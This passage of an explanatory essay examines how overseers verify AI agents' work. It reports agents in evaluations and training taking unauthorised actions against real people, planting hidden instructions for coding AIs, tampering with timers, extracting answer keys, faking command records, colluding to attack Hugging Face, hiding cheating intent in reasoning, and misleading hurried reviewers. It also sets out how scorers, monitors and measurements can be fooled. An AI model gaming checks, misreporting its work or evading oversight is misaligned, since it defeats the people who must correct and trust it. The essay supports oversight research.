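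In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American reports that agents contacted real people with malicious files, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The agents could do all this without breaking out of the test environment because the internet connection was open. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no harm.

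A check of the task result would have recorded only whether each run solved its challenge, even if the run also sent a stranger a malicious file. The institute found such actions by investigating what the agents had done. Spot checks could easily have missed them. An overseer who read the complete records of five random runs would have had about a 65 percent chance of seeing only clean ones.

If a later run uses an account that an earlier agent left behind, the run's success depends partly on what that agent did, and checking the later run alone cannot reveal this.

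In another case from 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Checking any answer the agent returned could show whether the answer was right, but not which files the agent had opened. Comparing the files before and after would not help much either, since opening a file normally doesn't change its contents.

### Comparing the whole final state

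One response is to check every record the agent could have changed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* for 507 office tasks in a test environment called Thinkingbox. The tasks are set in five invented businesses, including an online shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. A typical task is to refund one item of an order or change a booking.

Each attempt begins with a fresh copy of the business's database. The agent talks to a customer or employee, whom another AI model plays, and it can look up records, read the company's policy and make changes. When it finishes, the software compares the whole database with the one correct final version, which the researchers prepared in advance. It first compares hashes, short codes calculated from the data that in practice differ whenever the data differ. If they don't match, it lists the differences field by field.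 For 30 of the tasks, an AI model also judges whether the final message meets a requirement such as keeping a hotel's confidential information private. If $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the results of the checks, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the verdict is

$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i,$$

so a single failure makes the whole attempt fail. The agent can take any route to the result, but it fails if it refunds the wrong item, forgets to close the support ticket or opens a second ticket that nobody needs.

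This amounts to a frame condition on the whole database, and it catches many unintended changes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found unintended extra changes in 43 percent of them, or about 28 percent of all attempts. Some of these changes were probably part of an ordinary mistake, since an agent that updates the wrong customer's record both omits a required change and makes an extra one.

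Many failures also looked like successes. In 85 percent of the failed attempts, the agent finished normally. In 67 percent, it also changed something in the database and received no error message from its last tool. Li and colleagues deliberately chose weak signs of completion, so an overseer who looked up the refunded order would miss fewer failures.

One good result can also hide how unreliable a model is. Kimi K3, an openly available model, completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 68 of them in all 20. An overseer who approved it for a task after one perfect run, with no unwanted side effects, would often see it fail the next time.

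The comparison works because the software can read all 86 rows of the online shop's data and nobody else uses the shop during the attempt, so every difference comes from the agent. In a live cloud account, customers and staff change thousands of records while the agent works, and the overseer would have to figure out which changes were the agent's. Like any frame condition, the comparison also misses changes outside the database and anything the agent read without changing.

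Li and colleagues also had to know the right answer beforehand. Each of their tasks can have only one correct final state, so they left out tasks with several defensible outcomes. There are many good ways to resize a company's servers, and the head of infrastructure asked for help partly because she did not know which was best. *AppWorld*, an earlier benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, has tests that accept different solutions and still detect collateral changes, though they too run in simulated apps.

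For 477 of the tasks, the software does not check what the agent tells the customer at the end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, misreport it and still pass.

### Penalising impact

Other researchers have tried to discourage side effects without knowing the right final state. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much it changes the world. It is hard to define "how much" so that clearing temporary files brings a small penalty and deleting backups brings a large one.

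Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 to count the options an action removes. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the state $s$ that the agent has produced with a baseline state $s'$, for example the one that would exist if it had done nothing:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible states, and $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale of 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately). The penalty grows with every state that is harder to reach than it would have been.

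A simplified cloud account, for example, has four possible states, with or without the old backups and with or without a duplicate set of logs. If we ignore how long each step takes, $R$ is always 0 or 1. The agent can reach all four states from the baseline. It still can after deleting the duplicate logs, because it can copy the originals again, so the penalty is 0. After deleting the backups, it can no longer reach the two states that include them, so the penalty is $2/4=0.5$. The two deletions look the same on an itemised bill, but the measure gives them different penalties without anyone having to specify that backups matter.

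Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises an action $a$ for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\mathrm{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. If one of the goals were to restore last Tuesday's database, deleting the backups would reduce its value sharply. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it also penalises actions that increase the agent's abilities, such as giving itself access to more accounts. Turner and colleagues found that goals generated at random were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds. In 2020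 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported that a single random goal prevented many side effects in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life.

Both methods depend on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the present. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. The cloud agent might block customers from uploading files. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo the benefits of its own work. An agent that repaired a crashed web shop might cancel the orders that came in afterwards, because without the repair there would have been none. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but it can miss effects that unfold after the action. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed another approach, which rewards the agent for staying able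 to do tasks it might receive in future.

The developer must also choose how much weight to give the penalty. If the weight is too low, the agent still does the damage to complete the task, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing.

Applying either method to a real company would require a model that predicts what the agent could still do after each action. The grid worlds and SafeLife were simple enough to model this way, but a cloud account with unknown users is not. A world model for verification faces the same obstacle. Later benchmarks for business agents, such as Thinkingbox, compare the result with an expected state instead. Li and colleagues also used the verdicts from this comparison as the reward in training, so the agent got no reward if it made any unwanted change. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from completing 51.7 percent of attempts to 60.8 percent.

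Penalties for lost options do less to protect people from reversible harms. The setting that makes researchers pay for their downloads can be reversed with one click, so relative reachability would give it a penalty close to zero. But the researchers would keep paying until somebody switched it back.

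## What if the consequences come after the approval?

Checking results misses some harms because they have not happened yet. A decision whose effects last decades cannot meet the timing condition, which requires everything that matters to have happened by the time of the check. Nobody can train an agent by waiting decades to see how each of its decisions turned out.

An overseer who cares about effects that come after approval has to score an action by what she expects it to cause. Her score combines a forecast of what will happen with a judgement of how good that would be. She can improve the forecast by letting the agent act and watching the first results before scoring, but she still has to guess what will happen later.

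When an overseer scores an agent's work before its consequences appear, her foresight limits the agent, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Suppose the agent proposes basic research that would lead to a cancer treatment thirty years later. If the overseer can't see the connection, she gives the proposal a low score and the agent learns to propose something else. If she fails to foresee a harm and scores the work highly, the agent learns to cause that harm. One suggested way past this limit is to train the system to reason well, a short-term task that people can judge right away, and then let it reason for much longer than a person could. That works only if people can tell good reasoning from reasoning that merely looks good.

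### What waiting costs

An overseer could in principle wait for effects that take one year to appear rather than forty, but this would make reinforcement learning far too slow. The agent learns in rounds, because it can change only after its attempts are scored. A training run of 1,000 rounds takes about 17 hours if each check takes a minute, but 1,000 years if each check has to wait a year for the effects.

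If scores take a year to arrive, running more attempts at once still gives the developer only one round of feedback a year. A million attempts made in January all come from the same version of the agent, and their scores all arrive the following January. She could instead start a new batch every day. From the second year on, scores would arrive daily, but each would measure the agent as it was a year earlier.

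### Early indicators

People who run experiments have the same problem, and they usually deal with it by measuring something that shows up sooner. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studies price discounts, whose effects on revenue and customer retention take a long time to appear. Its early indicators include short-term revenue and how much content customers consume. Researchers use past data containing both early and late measures to fit a formula that predicts the late measures from the early ones, then apply it to the new experiment.

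This gives the right answer under a condition called surrogacy. If $A$ is the action, $S$ the early indicators and $Y$ the late outcome, the condition is

$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S).$$

Once we know the indicators, knowing which action produced them must not help us predict the late outcome any better. This condition is met most naturally when the action affects the late outcome only through the indicators.

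The cloud agent can violate the condition by signing one contract. Suppose the company will close an old product in three months, which will halve its cloud use. The agent can save 21 percent either by moving to smaller servers or by committing the company to a year of its current use in exchange for a discount.

| Action | First monthly bill | Cost over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $750,000 |
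| Smaller servers | $79,000 | $592,500 |
| One-year commitment | $79,000 | $948,000 |

The two ways of saving produce the same first bill, but over the year the commitment costs 26 percent more than doing nothing, because the contract keeps charging for machines that nobody uses any more. The first bill doesn't show these later charges. The overseer could catch them by adding outstanding commitments to her indicators, if she thought of it.

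The condition can also fail when the whole effect passes through the indicator. Suppose a streaming service starts playing the next episode automatically. Past data show that heavy viewers seldom cancel, because people who like the service both watch more and stay. But autoplay raises some people's viewing from six hours a week to ten, and they like the service less than other ten-hour viewers do. A retention forecast based on viewing hours is therefore too optimistic. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden cause of this kind can even make short-term engagement rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Newer methods try to correct for hidden causes, but the one proposed in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) still requires the assumption that the action affects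 the outcome only through the indicator.

Another assumption, comparability, is that the early and late measures are related in the same way in the new data as in the old. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that the two sets of data may differ greatly.

In practice the conditions need not hold exactly. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that its estimates remained robust under moderate violations and improved with more indicators. This is reassuring for a company comparing a few versions of its product. An agent trained to raise the indicator is a harder case, because it searches through many actions for the easiest ways to do so, and some of those do not appear in the old data.

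The overseer also cannot confirm the condition in advance. The statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for medical indicators in 1989, but *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls them conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Checking directly whether the late outcome depends on the action requires data on that outcome, and the indicator was meant to make those data unnecessary.

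### The heart drugs that passed the early check

In one of the best-known failures, doctors had a good reason to trust the indicator. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors therefore expected fewer extra beats to mean fewer sudden deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this.

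According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug could suppress their extra beats, so every patient in the comparison had already passed the early check.

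The researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

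About 8.3 percent of the patients on a drug died, against 3.5 percent on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called this difference in total deaths highly significant. At the placebo rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on a drug would have died instead of 63. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Watching for other warning signs would not have helped, because the two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems. When the researchers published their final analysis, they still didn't know how the drugs caused the deaths.

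Without the placebo group, waiting would not have been enough either. A doctor with 100 such patients on the drugs would have seen about eight die in ten months, when three or four would have died without the drugs. Because the patients had all recently had a heart attack, the doctor could easily have blamed the disease. An overseer who waits for the outcome of an agent's action likewise sees what followed the action but not what would have happened without it.

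The researchers then compared a third drug, moricizine, with a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* says that they stopped this trial too, after more deaths and cardiac arrests among those taking the drug. However, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from patients who had recently had heart attacks to people with many other heart conditions. An indicator that misleads for one group may still work for another.

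### Ratings given too early

A chatbot that gives advice has an early indicator too: the user's satisfaction when the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train on it. Their chatbots helped customers choose products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the features.

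A larger language model played the customer and judged the conversations. In the usual method, the judge compared two conversations as soon as the customer decided what to buy. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulation first showed what happened after the decision, for example whether the television met the customer's requirement. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible value was 1.

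One small chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value of its advice was −0.71. Since no purchase is worth less than −1, at least 71 percent of its customers must have bought something unsuitable. Training with simulated hindsight raised the average true value to 0.18, or to 0.12 when the chatbot's own less accurate model did the simulating. In one example, where none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the truth.

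Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Each person rated the conversation, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the conversation again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
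| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received similar first ratings, even though one gave much worse advice. The ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were also not significantly correlated with true value, while the other chatbot's ratings were. Training on the early rating therefore seems to have made that rating less informative.

The experiment tests only a mild delay. Whether a television has 8K resolution was already settled during the conversation, and the chatbot knew the answer. The participants also chose from prepared questions and shopped for invented needs. The experiment shows that ratings given too early can reward false claims, but it provides less evidence about advice whose outcome nobody knows yet.

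### Following merged code for months

Expert reviewers can judge AI-written code when they are deciding whether to merge it (add it to the project's main version). It is also easy to study what happens to merged code later, because software projects record every change. Several groups have used these records to follow code from AI agents, and they disagree about how well it lasts.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged contributions to 215 open-source projects for at least five months. Agents had written some of the lines and people the rest. The study calculated a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines were changed or deleted divided by the rate for human lines. The ratio was 0.83 when every contribution counted equally, so agents' lines lasted somewhat longer. When every line counted equally, a few huge contributions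 dominated and the difference was not statistically significant.

People change code to add features as well as to fix it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) separated these two kinds of change over a year in 182 projects. It also found no significant difference in how often agents' and human lines changed, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and a plausible range from 0.85 to 1.45. But agents' lines received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49 percent higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code.

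Automatic scanners could detect some of the problems when the code was merged. They flagged severe security weaknesses 1.5 times as often per line in agents' code as in human code. Xia and Miller also found that projects that merged more code without any review had to change agents' code more often, relative to human code. This is only a correlation, and these projects may differ in other ways.

In a second study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) found that Xia and Miller's result on bug fixes depended on how changes were sorted by purpose. Xia and Miller had tested their sorting method against one author's labels for 100 changes, and the two agreed closely. Rahman and colleagues also analysed their data in 88 ways and repeated the designs of five published studies. Code from agents that developers direct and supervise to varying degrees,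 mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of the analyses than chance would produce. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, seemed to change sooner in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses that treated every line as independent. When they allowed for lines in one project changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed this, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

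In a randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers modified code that others had written with or without AI assistants. This trial also found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was quicker or slower to modify, or that it ended up with different test coverage. It tested early assistants rather than agents that write whole contributions.

Together, the studies give little support to the fear that projects soon discard agents' code, and moderate support to the claim that it needs more bug fixes. Such evidence also takes time to appear. Half of the lines that changed in the first study did so only after about 40 days, so a check two weeks after merging would have missed most of the changes. The contributions in that study were made by the end of August 2025, so results published in 2026 describe agents that developers have since replaced.

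### What the overseer can do

The simplest remedy is to delay approval. Liang and colleagues work out how much a limited wait can miss. Suppose each day's consequences count $\gamma$ times as much as those of the day before. After the overseer has watched the day of the action and $N$ more, the share of the total possible value that she has not yet seen is

$$\gamma^{N+1}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, that is 73 percent after 30 days and 2.5 percent after a year. If she cares equally about every future day, no wait is long enough to give such a guarantee. She can't wait when an agent must act at once, for example to block an attack on a server, and waiting doesn't help people whom a finished action has already harmed.

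If the agent's steps are reversible, the overseer can approve them sooner. The cloud agent could switch a server off before deleting it, or keep deleted files for 90 days. But a file deleted in April would be gone by July, before the accounting department's program looked for it in December. Keeping files longer costs more, and keeping the backups in the same storage would cost the full $21,000 a month that deleting them was meant to save. Some steps can't be reversed, such as sending an email, leaking medical records and, usually, signing a contract.

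Staged release limits the damage by trying an action on a few cases first. To reveal a harm, a stage must include enough cases and last long enough. If 50 CAST patients had taken a drug and 50 a placebo, about four in the drug group and two in the placebo group would have died, a difference too small to notice. If an agent's changes ruined one company account in a thousand over a year, a month's trial on 100 accounts would have less than a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. An action can't be released in stages if it happens only once or reaches everyone immediately, such as publishing a dangerous piece of information.

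Simulating the consequences takes no waiting and puts nobody at risk. In RLHS the simulation isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its score by misleading the simulation. But the chatbot can still influence which product the customer buys, and the simulated result depends on that choice. If the simulation leaves out a product's drawbacks, training will favour recommending that product. Simulation can't be used when nobody knows how the harm comes about, as with the heart drugs. It could have caught the cost of the one-year commitment, which can be calculated from the contract and the company's plans, but only if somebody had entered the product's closing date.

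## What if the work changes the person or the measure that judges it?

Suppose the head of infrastructure tracks her costs on a dashboard that adds up the charges for the company's main cloud account. The agent opens a second account, moves servers that cost $21,000 a month into it, and changes nothing else. The total on the dashboard falls from $100,000 to $79,000, but the company still pays $100,000 across two bills.

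This breaks the independence condition. The cloud agent needs administrator access to resize the servers, and that access lets it change almost everything the dashboard depends on.

An agent can interfere at three points between the real costs and the overseer's approval:

- It can alter the measurement, as it does by opening the second account.
- It can exploit the scorer, the program that turns a measurement into a verdict. Suppose a script compares the amounts on two bills and ignores the currency. If the agent switches the billing to British pounds at 0.75 pounds to the dollar, the next bill is £75,000 and the script reports a saving of 25 percent.
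- It can influence the human judge. It might send her two hundred requests for approval a day until she stops reading them, or write such a reassuring report that she never opens the bill.

### Why this is worse than a blind spot

When the agent deleted the backups, the overseer knew nothing about them, but she was right about the bill. After the servers move to a second account, she is wrong about the bill, which is what she set out to measure.

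Checking the dashboard more carefully does not help. If she refreshed it every hour, asked colleagues to read it and had a program recompute the total, she would still get $79,000, because the dashboard adds up its charges correctly. She needs a figure that the agent cannot change, such as the payments leaving the company's bank account.

Stronger optimisation also makes tampering more likely. Suppose one plan in 10,000 tampers with the dashboard, and a tampering plan always scores best because it can show any saving at all. An agent that considers $n$ random plans and picks the one with the highest score will tamper with probability

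$$1-\left(1-10^{-4}\right)^n.$$

That is 0.1 percent for 10 plans, 9.5 percent for 1,000 plans and more than 99.99 percent for 100,000. An agent that searches widely enough can come across such a plan without any wish to deceive.

An honest plan can also improve the measured value only up to a limit that does not apply to tampering. In the earlier example of 12 units spread over three goods, the measured value could not rise above 4.9, because the agent had only 12 units to move. But an agent that moves every server to the second account can bring the dashboard to zero without saving any money.

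### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many locks and other devices, and its owner watches through a camera. The system works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
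2. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. A search procedure finds the actions with the highest rating, and the system carries them out.

The owner approves actions based on their predicted result and doesn't have to understand them, and some would be too complicated to follow. One sequence of actions might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond but keep a picture of it on camera, or put a convincing fake in its place. The predicted footage looks equally good in each case, so the first sequence cannot be rated higher.

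More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend several independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. They also think an owner is in a dangerous position if she has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

They propose to get the missing information from the predictor. If the camera will show a diamond only because somebody has tampered with it, the predictor's calculations must account for the tampering, or it could not predict the footage accurately. The developer could therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it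 also answers honestly when a stronger AI does something they can't follow.

But two reporters do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, because it converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
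|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Training: somebody clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | No | No | No | No |
| In use: somebody swaps in a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

More training cases of the same kind won't distinguish the two reporters, because people can label only the cases they understand, and both reporters give the same answers on those. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. The human simulator doesn't help the owner, because its answers are as wrong about the fake as the ratings were.

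The example shows that this training can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues thought simple training could plausibly produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. They still rejected the method because they wanted one that works in the worst case, so a single coherent counterexample was enough.

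In 2023 Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested ways to detect tampering with measurements. They built four datasets of text examples, in which each example had several measurements meant to determine whether something had happened. In some examples every measurement was positive because it had happened, and in others because the measurements had been tampered with. The task was to tell these cases apart using a model that could predict the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

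Those examples were artificial, but by 2025 developers and testers were seeing AI agents tamper with real measurements. In June of that year, METR reported that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, it interfered with the clock the scoring software used, so the program always appeared fast. METR's staff noticed because they read what the agent had done.

### Three scores for one model

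A year later, cheating prevented METR (2026) from getting a reliable score for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

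METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
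|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its horizon is below 20 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 50 percent (three out of six) and the horizon is about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours.

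The lowest figure is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The highest figure includes the model's skill at cheating. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the range for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an unnoticed cheat counts as a success.

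METR considers none of the three robust, so it had to rely on evidence from outside the test, as the overseer has to look at the bank account. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review.

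### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to find out how a test would score them. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof.

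Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but those stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

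Within hours of starting to share messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it, which was enough for full marks. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

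METR concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents gave other motives in their written reasoning, such as finding the solution to a particular task. OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions online, but agrees that many kept going after they had the flag because of what they expected the scorer to check.

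METR's conclusion is based on what agents wrote while they worked. There were about 1,300 of these records, most too long for a person to read in full. The three investigators had six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They caught it making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but said they could not rule that out. The finding is the best available, although the investigation did not fully meet the independence condition.

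An overseer who checked only the flags would have counted the agents' shortcut as a success. A scorer that also read the record of each attempt would have caught it, but the agents expected such a scorer and so were already working on false records. METR found at least 96 records that showed fake output for a command. All were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

Most of the agents' deception targeted the scorer, and METR rarely saw an agent try to mislead people. The agents also ran without the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. But some of the behaviour had developed during training, when a scorer determined the rewards. One agent that had to recreate a software package obtained the original, handed in a copy and received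 a high reward. Attempts to find hidden files or scoring code became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and training reinforced them.

### A record that training leaves alone

The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so they have had little reason to make it look good. The reasoning remained useful evidence. OpenAI estimates that if its automatic monitors, which read reasoning, had been running on this test, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

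An earlier experiment shows how a developer can lose this evidence. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing that it meant to, so its reasoning became less useful as a warning.

This creates a problem for one of OpenAI's remedies. The company is using more scorers that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for stopping when a task is broken, which removes one reason to cheat on impossible tasks. But a scorer can judge the method only from a record of it, so training may also teach agents to produce records that look proper. An overseer could keep a second record that doesn't affect any reward and use it only to check whether the first is still reliable.

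If she finds a problem in the second record and retrains the agent until the problem no longer appears, she has in effect trained on that record too. METR made a related point in June about GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if later models misbehave less visibly, METR wrote, they may have learned to evade detection.

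### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

A model can learn through training to exploit the weaknesses of human scorers in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

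They then hired people to judge the answers, without telling them whether a model had written each one before or after its training. For the questions, 35 reviewers from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes for each answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more when they judged correctly.

Training barely raised the share of correct answers, but reviewers approved more answers afterward. In the table, a wrong approval means a reviewer accepted an incorrect answer. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate of wrong approvals only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

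| Training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: imitates judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions: imitates general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs: passes the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

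In the first row, reviewers choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time after the models were trained. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and passed the reviewers' tests but failed on other inputs.

The programming result differs from the other two because no human judgement went into the reward. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation among the reviewers themselves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model learns to pass the few checks that a hurried person tends to make.

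Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their article, they call their evidence "not comprehensive", but they doubt that we can learn much from the original study about how far standard training makes models misleading.

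The criticism concerns how the models came to mislead people, so the study is now only weak evidence that ordinary training makes models do this. It is still evidence that people in a hurry can approve most of the wrong answers from a model that has learned to please a flawed judge. Liang and colleagues found something similar with chatbots trained on immediate ratings. Customers rated these chatbots about as highly as better-informed advisers until the customers learned what they had bought.

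Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from inside the model, much as the reporter would in the vault. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. The bugs affected how those models learned, so the failure may not carry over to others. Still, success with deliberately planted faults doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

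### Tired reviewers as a training signal

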